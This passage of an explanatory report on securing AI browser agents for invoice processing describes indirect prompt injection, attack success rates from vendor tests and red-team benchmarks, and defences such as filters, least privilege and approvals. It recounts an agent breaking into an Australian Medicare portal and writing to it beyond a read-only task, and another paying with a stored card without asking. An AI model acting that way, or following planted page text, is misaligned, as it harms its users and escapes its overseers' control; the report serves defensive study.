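Forever Security demonstrated the attack in its own tests, and The Hacker News reports no use by criminals. The attacker must first get the extension installed, but malicious extensions have reached many users. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions hiding malware in images*, reports that Microsoft removed 119 extensions downloaded 2.6 million times since 2021. Microsoft has also described malicious extensions that posed as AI assistants and collected data from workplace browsers, where employees often grant such tools access to every page.

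CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack victims’* reports another, similar flaw in Claude's extension, which let other extensions take control of it. For the wholesaler, the simplest protection is to allow no other extensions in the browser that handles its invoices.

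## Instructions planted in web pages

An agent can be attacked through the pages it reads even if the browser has no other extensions. If a supplier's invoice contains a line addressed to AI agents, the agent receives that line together with the total and may act on it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, calls this indirect prompt injection, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. The attack is indirect because the attacker never talks to the model, unlike in a direct injection, where the person typing to a chatbot tries to make it break its own rules.

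### Why a model can mistake page text for an instruction

The harness sends the model the vendor's standing rules, the user's task and the current page as one long sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the user's words more weight than the page's. But that weighting is only a learned tendency. The model chooses its next action based on the whole sequence, and nothing in its design stops a sentence on the page from affecting that action as much as a sentence from the user.

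Older software deals with a similar problem by keeping commands and data apart. A program that searches a customer database can send a fixed command with a blank for the name, and the database treats whatever fills the blank as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such blank because it receives commands and data as the same kind of text.

An agent needs some of the instructions on a page, so it can't ignore them all. The portal may require dates in a certain format or display a notice that invoices have moved to another tab, and the clerk would want the agent to comply. The agent therefore has to judge whether an instruction belongs to its task, and it may not be able to tell from the wording alone. A notice that the supplier has a new email address for invoice queries could come from the supplier or from a thief.

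The clerk may never see the planted text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes text hidden in the comments of a page's code and in its metadata, background information that a browser doesn't display. The model may receive a hidden comment if the harness passes on the page's code. If the harness sends only screenshots, the comment is left out, but the model can still read planted words inside a picture.

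Attackers don't need to own the site either. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, note that a site's owners, its contributors and outside attackers can all embed instructions in its pages. On the supplier's portal, a contributor might be another customer who posts product reviews.

### Scripts and workflows with a model step

A scripted robot has no step for following a planted instruction, but it can still copy false data. If it copies the account number from a forged invoice, it enters the thief's number in the accounting system. This is ordinary invoice fraud, and the usual defence is to compare the number with the one already on file.

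A scripted workflow with a model step shares some of an agent's vulnerability to planted instructions. The script fixes the order of the steps, so planted text can't add a new one. It can only change the model's answer, and the possible harm depends on what the workflow does with that answer.

| What the model does in the workflow | What planted text could cause |
|---|---|
| Reads the total from the PDF | The script enters a wrong amount |
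| Sorts documents into invoices, reminders and credit notes | A reminder goes through as a new invoice, and the firm pays twice |
| Decides whether an invoice needs a person's approval | An inflated invoice skips the approval |

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports an attack of the third kind outside the laboratory. Someone had planted text to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, the first such case the team had observed. The attacker didn't need to control any tools, because a wrong verdict from the model was enough.

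Repair agents add a less obvious weakness, because anyone who controls a page can make a selector fail by renaming a button, and so choose when the agent reads the page. An agent that can only suggest a new selector is therefore much safer than one that can take over the whole job.

### What Google found on the public web

For Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published in April, the company's researchers searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Each monthly snapshot holds 2 to 3 billion pages. The search had three stages:

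1. A program looked for phrases that often appear in prompt injections.
2. Google's Gemini model judged what each suspicious passage was for, and whether it fitted the rest of the page or seemed out of place.
3. People reviewed the results.

The later stages were necessary because most passages found by a simple search were harmless text from research papers, teaching material and articles about prompt injection. After the researchers removed these, most of the remaining cases fell into a few categories.

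| Category | Purpose of the planted text |
|---|---|
| Harmless pranks | To change the tone of an assistant's answers |
| Helpful guidance | To add context to AI summaries of the page |
| Search promotion | To make assistants recommend a business |
| Deterring agents | To keep AI systems away, or trap them on a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | To make an assistant send out private data |
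| Destruction | To make an assistant delete the files on its user's computer |

The malicious cases were mostly crude. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, one of which was clearly a site owner's experiment. It judged the destructive instructions unlikely to work, and it saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could be, for example, from 25 to 33. Cases would triple in a year at that pace, but three months is a short period to extrapolate from.

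The scan probably missed many injections. It could find only text that resembled known patterns, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any page behind a login. The scan could not reach the supplier's portal, the clerk's email or the PDFs. It also counted planted text whether or not the text had ever misled an agent.

Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because AI systems are no longer as poor at carrying out malicious actions once an attacker has misled them. Improvements in reliability also make agents more useful to attackers, because an agent needs to be reliable to complete a theft, just as it does to complete an invoice.

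### Planted text aimed at working systems

Unit 42 published its findings in March 2026, a month before Google. It used telemetry, the data that security products collect while in use, to observe planted text on real web pages instead of building test pages. VPNCentral reports that the team documented 22 techniques for constructing the text.

The aims ranged more widely than in Google's scan. According to SoftwareSeni's *IPI in the Wild*, the mildest instructions were meant to stop AI systems from copying a site or to make them produce irrelevant output. More serious ones were meant to make an agent buy a subscription, and the worst were meant to take over accounts, leak sensitive information or destroy data. As with Google's scan, finding these instructions doesn't show that any agent followed them.

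Forcepoint, another security company, published findings in April. Help Net Security reports that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint did find the same templates on several unrelated sites, which suggested to its researchers that some attackers were using shared tools. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against such threats, so they have a reason to stress the danger, while Google sells AI systems and has some reason to play it down. All three still describe an early stage, with many experiments and little evidence of large losses.

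Laboratory attacks are much more advanced than those found in the scans. The attacks by Trail of Bits and Zenity Labs in the previous section took private data or made commercial agents act against their users. The researchers could choose the page and the task and keep trying until something worked, so their results show what a patient attacker could do, rather than what most people who plant instructions have done so far. A firm deciding whether to use an agent next year should still give more weight to the demonstrations than to the scans, because published methods tend to spread.

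### Attempts and scenarios

AI companies also test their own models, and some publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a browser test with 129 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent always encountered a planted instruction while doing a task, and a program checked whether it carried the instruction out. The attacker had ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 repeats the test with 110 scenarios.

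The table gives the results with "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
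| | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |
| September, 110 scenarios | Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 0.09% | 1 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 | 0% | 0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 0% | 0 |

Success rates per attempt and per scenario can differ widely. In July, attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded in 3.70% of attempts but in 8.5% of scenarios. About 48 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, all in 11 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one. Most attacks therefore failed every time, but those in the 11 scenarios succeeded on average in more than four attempts out of ten, so an attacker who finds one that works can use it again.

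A more capable model isn't necessarily better at resisting planted instructions. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model at the time of the July test, but attacks on it succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on the smaller Sonnet 5. More reasoning didn't always help either. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 17.8% of attempts without thinking and 31.5% with it.

Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards and combines two filters around the model. The test ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent product that always uses at least one of these filters, so no Cowork user faces the rates in the "no safeguards" columns. The zeros apply only with auto mode on, and Anthropic gives no browser results for users who leave it off. A firm that runs the same model in its own harness, without Anthropic's filters, should expect rates closer to those without safeguards.

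Even the zeros are uncertain. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of all similar scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still have a 5% chance of containing none. Anthropic also selected the scenarios for the quality of their attacks rather than sampling web pages at random. That probably made the test harder than ordinary browsing, but the test couldn't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

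### A small chance repeated many times

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a $p = 0.5\%$ chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$. An agent that reads hostile text every day therefore faces a serious risk even if any single attempt is very unlikely to succeed.

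Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public competitions in which people try to mislead agents with planted text. It turned the attacks into a benchmark with help from model developers and from British and American government institutes. Single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time on this benchmark.

Real attempts aren't independent, as the concentration of successes in a few browser scenarios also suggests. For 15 attempts against Opus 4.8, the formula gives 7.2%, but Gray Swan measured 5.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose single-attempt rate was 3.1%, the formula gives 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The formula overstates the risk because some attacks fail however often the attacker repeats them. The 39% is therefore more useful as an illustration of how small success rates can add up over repeated attempts than as a forecast.

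Gray Swan updates the benchmark as new competitions produce new attacks. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the September version had 37 and 1,804. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not reported | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
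| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not reported | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | not reported |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 more than doubled in two months. The test conditions had changed slightly, but the new attacks are the most likely reason. An attack success rate therefore goes out of date even if the model stays the same.

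The Claude models did best in both versions. Among the other companies' models in September, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is imperfect because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protection against prompt injection but reached the others through their public services, which may have had extra protection. Models that people attacked in the competitions also tend to do worse, because the attacks suit them, so Anthropic left them out of its September results.

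The averages also combine results for programming, tool calls and screen operation, which differ in a way that matters for browser agents. Within 15 attempts, attackers misled Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it was operating a screen, 0.3% when it was programming and never when it was calling tools.

### Attackers who adapt

Gray Swan's attacks weren't written to mislead Fable 5.1 in particular. A fixed collection of attacks tests how a model handles known methods, but a determined attacker would change the text based on the model's responses. Anthropic warns that fixed collections can therefore give false confidence.

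In July, Anthropic described its browser test as adaptive. In September, it explained more precisely that the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them on the newer ones. The zeros with auto mode therefore show that attacks made for an older model didn't work on the newer ones, which is a weaker result than withstanding an attacker who has studied the new model together with its filters.

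Anthropic tests the security of tasks on screens with Shade, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan. Shade refines its attacks directly on the test scenarios and has 200 attempts at each. VentureBeat reports that by the 200th attempt, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages are probably shares of scenarios, as the table assumes, because they equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests used 14 scenarios.

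| Model, with thinking | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is large, although there were only 14 scenarios and the attacker may have changed between tests. The share of attack attempts that succeeded also fell, from 7.14% for Opus 4.8 to 0.54% for Opus 5 in July. The safeguards made little difference here, so almost all of this progress came from the models.

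A mistake in the test settings can make such results badly wrong. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking on the newer models. After the correction, attacks on Opus 5 without thinking succeeded in 3.57% of attempts, compared with the 0.39% Anthropic had reported in July. A firm that turned thinking off to save money would have relied on a figure about one-ninth of the corrected rate.

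In programming tasks, the attack success rate depended heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. In the September tests against Opus 5 with thinking and without filters, the old version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the new version in 90.93%. The new version succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

Anthropic considers the new attacker unrealistically strong because it practised on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts may alert someone. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.93% as a forecast. But both tests used the same model, so the low rate against the old attacker was partly due to that attacker's weakness. Anthropic hasn't published a similar test of browser agents with the stronger attacker, and a result of zero in that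 test would be much better evidence of security than the present one.

People can also attack a product in use. Anthropic has run bug bounties in which participants attacked its latest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 wasn't ready when that model came out.

### Training models to resist

The first defence is to train the model to refuse planted instructions. Anthropic does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and gets a reward for good ones. The model works on imitation web pages that contain planted instructions. It gets a reward when it recognises an instruction as planted and refuses to follow it, even if the text is written to sound authoritative or urgent. Over many rounds, these rewards make the model more likely to refuse.

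This training works best against attacks similar to those in the practice pages, so Anthropic also employs people to look for new ones. It reports that they find creative attacks more consistently than automated systems do. Each new attack can be used in later training, but only after defenders have found it.

Training a model to distrust every request on a page may also make it ignore legitimate ones, such as a portal's instruction to choose a delivery address. The attack success rate doesn't measure these failures, so a buyer should also ask how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with its protections on.

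### Filters before and after the model

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, here harmless and suspicious. Anthropic places one kind, which it calls a probe, between the page and the model to flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Auto mode adds a second classifier that checks each action the model proposes and blocks those that look dangerous. In the invoice job, the first might flag a strange paragraph in a PDF, and the second might stop the agent from sending the PDF to an unknown address.

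PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a similar combination at Microsoft. The company filters input and uses a method called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart, so that the model can more easily distinguish a web page from the user's request. This restores some of the separation between commands and data, but it still depends on the model not following instructions in the untrusted text.

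Some safeguards stop far more attacks than others. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an attacker that combined known methods and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. These rates can't be compared with the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, because the tests used different attacks.

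How much a second filter helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If each filter missed 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both if the misses were independent, but 10% would if both missed the same attacks. Anthropic designed its two filters to act at different points so that they would fail independently. The browser results are consistent with independent failure but don't prove it.

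The programming tests with the stronger attacker suggest that a model and a filter can share weaknesses.

| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |

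The probes stopped four fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only a fifth of those on Sonnet 5, probably because Sonnet 5 already resisted the attacks that were easy to recognise and the rest were hard for the probes to detect too. A firm that adds a good filter to a resistant model may therefore gain less than it expects.

Filters can also stop harmless work. Google's simple search mostly found articles about prompt injection. An input filter using similar patterns might flag a supplier's newsletter that warns customers about it.

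Safeguards built for other purposes can weaken resistance to planted instructions. When a separate filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly about hacking or dangerous biology, an older model answers instead. In the September browser test, 29 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards. Of these, 21 happened after such a switch, 20 of them against Opus 4.8, although only about one run in six involved a switch. A buyer who chooses a model for its resistance should find out which other models may answer in its place.

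### Whether the problem is nearly solved

Some coverage of the July results was optimistic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the zero across 129 scenarios a big deal, but notes that the result depends on auto mode. It contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Optimists can point to real progress. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate in the browser test fell by almost 90% before any filters were applied. The few attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 in September were all in scenarios that Anthropic rated low in severity. Spam filters have made email usable without stopping all spam, and defenses might do the same for agents.

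But a misled agent may send out a customer list or pay a false invoice, which is much worse than an unwanted email wasting a few seconds of its reader's time. An attack success rate that is acceptable for an agent summarising news may be far too high for one that can make payments. Progress is also uneven. In Gray Swan's September results, attacks on most of the other companies' models succeeded at least 24% of the time within 15 attempts.

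OpenAI's statement is about a guarantee, which testing can't provide. As long as a model reads commands and data together and has only learned to prefer some over others, some text may override that preference. The stronger version of Shade found such texts for Opus 5 in all 40 programming scenarios. OpenAI sells browser agents and might benefit from lowering expectations, but Anthropic similarly wrote in November 2025 that the problem was far from solved and that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk.

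"Nearly solved" is therefore too strong, even for Anthropic's own products. The tests support a narrower claim, that the best agents now resist most known attacks and good filters stop most of the rest. Newer models may do better. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), again has a section on prompt injection. A buyer should check there whether the attackers had studied the new model or reused older attacks.

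The pages the wholesaler's agent visits may matter as much as the model it uses. Suppose the agent reads 2,500 invoices a year and one in 500 contains planted text, so it encounters five attempts a year. At Opus 5's July rate without safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 17%. At the rate for Opus 4.8 with auto mode, it is about 0.4%. If the agent also browsed public forums and encountered 100 attempts a year, those chances would rise to about 98% and 8%. These figures overstate the risk because they treat attempts as independent, but 100 attempts still expose the wholesaler to more risk than five. The wholesaler can keep the number of attempts low by letting the agent open only its suppliers' portals, and can reduce the damage from a successful attack by restricting what the agent can do.

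## Harmful actions on live systems, and the limits that contain them

A planted instruction usually does its damage when the agent goes beyond reading and takes an action, such as making a payment or sending an email. A mistake by the agent can do the same damage with no attacker involved. If the wholesaler's agent misreads the invoice list, it can easily read it again, but rereading won't recover money it has already paid to the wrong supplier.

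### Why writing is riskier than reading

Ali and colleagues reflect this difference in their definition of agentic AI, which covers only systems that change the state of other systems. They argue that such changes raise the risk because errors spread into records, workflows and later decisions. Suppose an agent misses the decimal point in a €412.50 invoice for hinges and enters €41,250. The evening payment run may pay that amount, the monthly report will include it, and a manager may cut the hinge budget in response. Correcting the entry a month later won't undo the payment or the manager's decision.

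| Action | How the firm can try to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Ask the bank or the recipient to return the money | The recipient has spent it or refuses |
| Sent email | Send a correction | The recipient has read or forwarded the first email |
| Deleted record | Restore a backup | Changes since the last backup are gone |
| Duplicate invoice | Enter a reversal | The firm has already paid twice |

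An agent can also do harm when it is only trying to read a site, because some links confirm an order or cancel a subscription as soon as software opens them.

### A retry that pays twice

Suppose the "post invoice" script sends an invoice for €412.50 to the accounting system, which pays new invoices every evening. The system saves the invoice, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the script. The script reports a timeout after 30 seconds.

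The script would see exactly the same timeout if the invoice had never arrived. In that case it should send the invoice again, but here a second attempt would create a second payment. Let $d$ be the chance that the request never arrives, and $c$ the chance that the system saves the invoice but the confirmation goes missing. After a timeout, the chance that the invoice is already in the system is

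$$\frac{c}{c+d}.$$

If $c$ is 0.2% and $d$ is 0.3%, that chance is 40%. With 2,500 invoices a year, the script would time out 12 or 13 times, and a robot that always retried would enter about five invoices twice.

A unique transaction number, which programmers call an idempotency key, prevents this:

1. Before the first attempt, the script creates a number for the invoice, such as 7F3A, and stores it.
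2. The script sends the number with the invoice, and the accounting system saves both together.
3. The confirmation goes missing, so the script sends the same invoice with the same number.
4. The accounting system finds 7F3A among the numbers it has already processed. It returns the original confirmation and saves nothing new.

If the first request never arrived, the system finds no record of 7F3A at the last step and saves the invoice as usual. The script can therefore retry whether or not the first request went through.

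The number has to stay the same for every attempt to submit the same invoice. A script that creates a new number for each attempt, or loses the old one in a crash, gets no protection. The accounting system also has to save the number and the invoice in a single operation, because otherwise two requests that arrive almost together could both pass the check. It should also reject a known number that comes with a different total, which could happen if a model rereads the PDF and extracts a different amount.

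An agent that restarts the whole job may call the script again and get a new number. The firm can avoid this by building the number from the supplier's account and the invoice number, which are the same on every attempt. This fails if the model reads the letter O as a zero on one attempt but not on another.

A form on a screen rarely lets a robot supply such a number. Instead, before retrying, the robot should pause in case the first save is still in progress, then search the accounting system for the invoice. If the search doesn't show whether the invoice was saved, a clerk should decide what to do. The same search helps prevent the robot from repeating a job that an agent finished but never reported as done.

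Automatic retries are common. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public workflows that use language models on n8n, a platform for connecting applications and services. They counted 1,854 steps that retry after a failure and only 111 that stop the run with an error. Many of those retries must be harmless, such as repeated searches, but the count doesn't separate them from retries that repeat a payment or a message.

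### An overwritten spreadsheet

Two cases from 2026 show what agents can do to live systems even with no known attacker. *We let Chrome's Auto Browse agent surf the web for us* (Whitwam, 2026) describes the milder one, a test for the news site Ars Technica. Whitwam asked Chrome's agent to go through a month of his Gmail, collect the contact details of people who had sent him publicity, and put them in a new Google Sheets spreadsheet. A search for "PR" would have found dozens of emails, but the agent tried to enter only two contacts, overwrote fields as it went, and put a date in an unlabeled column.

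The spreadsheet was new, so Whitwam lost no existing records. In the wholesaler's supplier list, the same mistake could overwrite a phone number or bank account number, and the new value might look like an ordinary update. Whitwam couldn't tell whether the tool that read Gmail or the agent's handling of the spreadsheet mainly caused the mistake.

He gave this task 1 out of 10. The same agent earned 10 out of 10 for finding an electricity plan, which required using filters and menus but not changing any records. This was an informal test of a preview product, with at most a few attempts per task, so it can't show how often such errors happen. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes the agent as experimental, warns of potentially harmful results, and makes the user responsible for what the agent does.

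### The Medicare portal

The more serious case occurred in June 2026, when OpenAI was using an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

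OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The model had therefore written to a live government system, although its task only required reading.

The known harm is small. *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, said the agent had accessed aggregated medical statistics but no individual's medical data. He called the impact relatively minor and said the system had not been compromised in any way, though this last claim is hard to reconcile with the test file.

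OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had read personal information or passwords, deleted data or kept its access. That finding comes from the company that ran the agent, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nothing else happened. Marles said a taskforce would investigate whether the breach was illegal. The official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, has sections on criminal offences and the duty to report such incidents.

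The reporting was slow at both ends:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review covering billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

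In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites and for its response. The prime minister's office heard only nine days after the email. If the agent had deleted something in June, the agency would have had to discover the loss itself or wait until September for an explanation.

### Restricting what an agent can reach

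A firm can instruct its agent never to delete a record without asking, but the agent may do it anyway. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested this by attaching policies to office tasks on websites, including rules about when to ask for consent. On average, the agents followed every policy in less than two thirds of the tasks they completed. Newer agents should do better, but limits are more reliable when they are enforced by account permissions and code that the agent can't change.

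The most basic of these limits is least privilege, which means giving the agent's account only the rights its job requires. If the account has no right to change bank details, the agent can't change them, even if it misreads a page or follows a planted instruction. The main drawback is the work of determining which rights the job requires, since every missing right stops a run. Some systems also don't allow rights to be restricted. A supplier's portal, for example, may offer each customer only one kind of account, with full rights. Least privilege also can't prevent misuse of the rights the job does require, so an agent allowed to create invoices can still create wrong ones.

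A separate browser profile keeps the agent away from the clerk's email, payroll and bank. Setting it up takes little effort, since the clerk only has to sign in to two sites. The agent can still do harm on those two sites, and a product may store the agent's memory outside the profile. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues found that text planted in memory files can be used to attack later sessions as well as the current one, according to a summary in UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*. The firm can probably turn memory off for a job as regular as the invoices.

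A list of allowed sites restricts the agent to the portal and the accounting system. This blocks most of the hostile web and, if the list applies to every request the browser makes, many ways of sending data out. Someone has to update the list when the portal moves its login page to a new address. An allowed site can still carry hostile text, because websites include a lot of material from other companies. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements in which such third parties appeared on 92% of pages, and the median site among the top thousand included 66 of them.

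The list might not have prevented the Medicare breach either. The portal publishes statistics on medical spending, so anyone writing a list for that research task could reasonably have included it. A filter that allowed only ordinary page views would have been stricter, but harder to build.

### Fixed code and spending caps

The wholesaler can let the agent propose a payment while fixed code makes it. The code takes the bank account from the supplier's master record and ignores any account number on the PDF. It compares the total with the order and rejects an invoice that the firm has already paid. This prevents payments to invented account numbers and most duplicate payments. The code takes time to develop and will hold up legitimate exceptions, such as a supplier that has changed banks. A wrong total will still get through if it is close enough to the total on the order.

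Fixed code protects the wholesaler only if the agent has no other way to pay. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers sent Comet to an imitation Walmart shop to order an Apple Watch. The agent sometimes paid within seconds, using the user's stored card and delivery address, without asking first. The wholesaler should therefore keep saved cards out of the agent's browser profile.

A spending cap limits the loss from bad payments, though some will still go through. It needs a daily total as well as a limit on each payment, because a limit of €1,000 per payment doesn't stop 30 payments of €900. The loss depends just as much on how long it takes someone to notice. If the bank lets the agent's account spend €5,000 a day and a clerk reviews the payments once a week, the firm can lose €25,000 over five working days. The bank or payment service should enforce the cap, since an agent that miscounts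 its own spending could exceed it.

Caps on payment amounts delay legitimate large invoices and don't stop an agent from deleting records or sending embarrassing emails. Caps on the number of tasks are even weaker, because a single task can include many purchases or edits. Google, for example, limits Chrome's agent to 20 multi-step tasks a day on one paid plan and 200 on another.

### Asking a person first

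Human approval can stop a wrong action that every other limit allows. A clerk may know that a supplier never charges €4,000 for hinges, or that an order was cancelled last week. But approval takes the clerk's time, and it protects the firm only if the clerk reads the request.

People often don't read permission requests. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of the phone users it studied paid attention to the list of permissions when installing an app. That figure doesn't transfer directly to a clerk approving payments, who has more reason to look than someone installing a game but also faces many more requests.

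Confirmation requests can become tiresome. When Whitwam asked Chrome's agent to add discounted PlayStation 5 games to his wishlist, it requested confirmation before adding each one. The job took about 15 minutes, with long pauses for the confirmations. He had to stay at the screen to respond, and he still couldn't rely on the agent's choices because it failed to distinguish PlayStation 5 games from PlayStation 4 games.

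A firm can catch more mistakes by asking for approval less often. Suppose 25 of the wholesaler's 2,500 payments a year are wrong. A clerk who has to approve all 2,500 and stops reading most of them might catch 40% of the errors, or 10. If fixed rules instead send the clerk only the 250 unusual payments, such as those to new accounts or for unusually high amounts, and 20 of the 25 errors are among them, a clerk who reads them properly and catches 90% finds 18. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a firm should choose which requests to send for approval as carefully as it chooses the person who answers them.

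The approval request should also show the clerk the supplier, the account number, the amount and the original PDF. A prompt such as "Allow the agent to continue?" gives the clerk nothing to check. Fixed code should assemble the request, because an agent that has misread the invoice will describe it wrongly, and a misled agent may describe a theft as a routine payment.

An approval workflow also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Tang and colleagues describe a published n8n template that handles this well. A model drafts content, and the workflow sends an approval request by email or through Slack, a workplace chat service. If the reviewer approves, the workflow publishes the content. A rejection goes to a separate step, and a request that times out goes to a manager instead of being treated as approved.

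Researchers are also trying to reduce the number of permission requests. The UW lab lists a survey of 21 proposals for agent permission systems and a framework that compares six designs for permission assistants. In another project, Wu, Yang and colleagues studied what influences people's decisions to share data with agents, and trained a model to predict those decisions. Such a model could answer routine requests on the clerk's behalf. It would need examples of careful decisions, because if the clerk approves everything, the model will learn to do the same.

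### Undo and logs

Some irreversible actions have a reversible substitute. The agent can save an email as a draft, archive a record instead of deleting it, and place a payment in a queue that the bank processes in the evening. Tang and colleagues make the same distinction between a workflow that drafts a Gmail reply and one that sends it, because only the first lets a person decide whether to send the reply.

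These substitutes add some delay and use some storage, and they help only if someone notices the mistake before it can no longer be undone. A full restore can also erase correct changes. If the agent overwrote one phone number on Monday and the firm restores Sunday's backup on Thursday, it loses three days of correct changes along with the wrong one. The system should therefore keep the old value of each field so that a clerk can reverse a single edit.

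Logs don't prevent harmful actions by themselves, but they make it faster to find what went wrong. For each change, a useful log records the old value, the new value, the transaction number and the page the agent had seen. The agent should not have permission to edit the log. Screenshots make the log more useful but may contain bank details, so the firm has to protect the log too.

The usual weakness of a log is that nobody reads it. OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct the Medicare breach, but took about eight weeks to document it because the incident surfaced only in a retrospective review. A simple automatic alert helps more than a complete archive that people open after a complaint. For the invoice job, fixed code could warn the clerk whenever the agent changes anything other than a new invoice.

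### Designs that keep page text out of the plan

Least privilege and approvals don't change the agent itself. The model still reads the user's request and the page together and may follow instructions in either, even after training to resist planted ones. Other designs divide the work so that text from a page can't determine the agent's next action.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called CaMeL. For the invoice job, it would work roughly like this:

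1. One model sees only the clerk's request. It writes a short program that fetches the list, reads three fields from each PDF and posts each invoice.
2. A second model reads the PDFs. It has no tools and can only fill in the three fields.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
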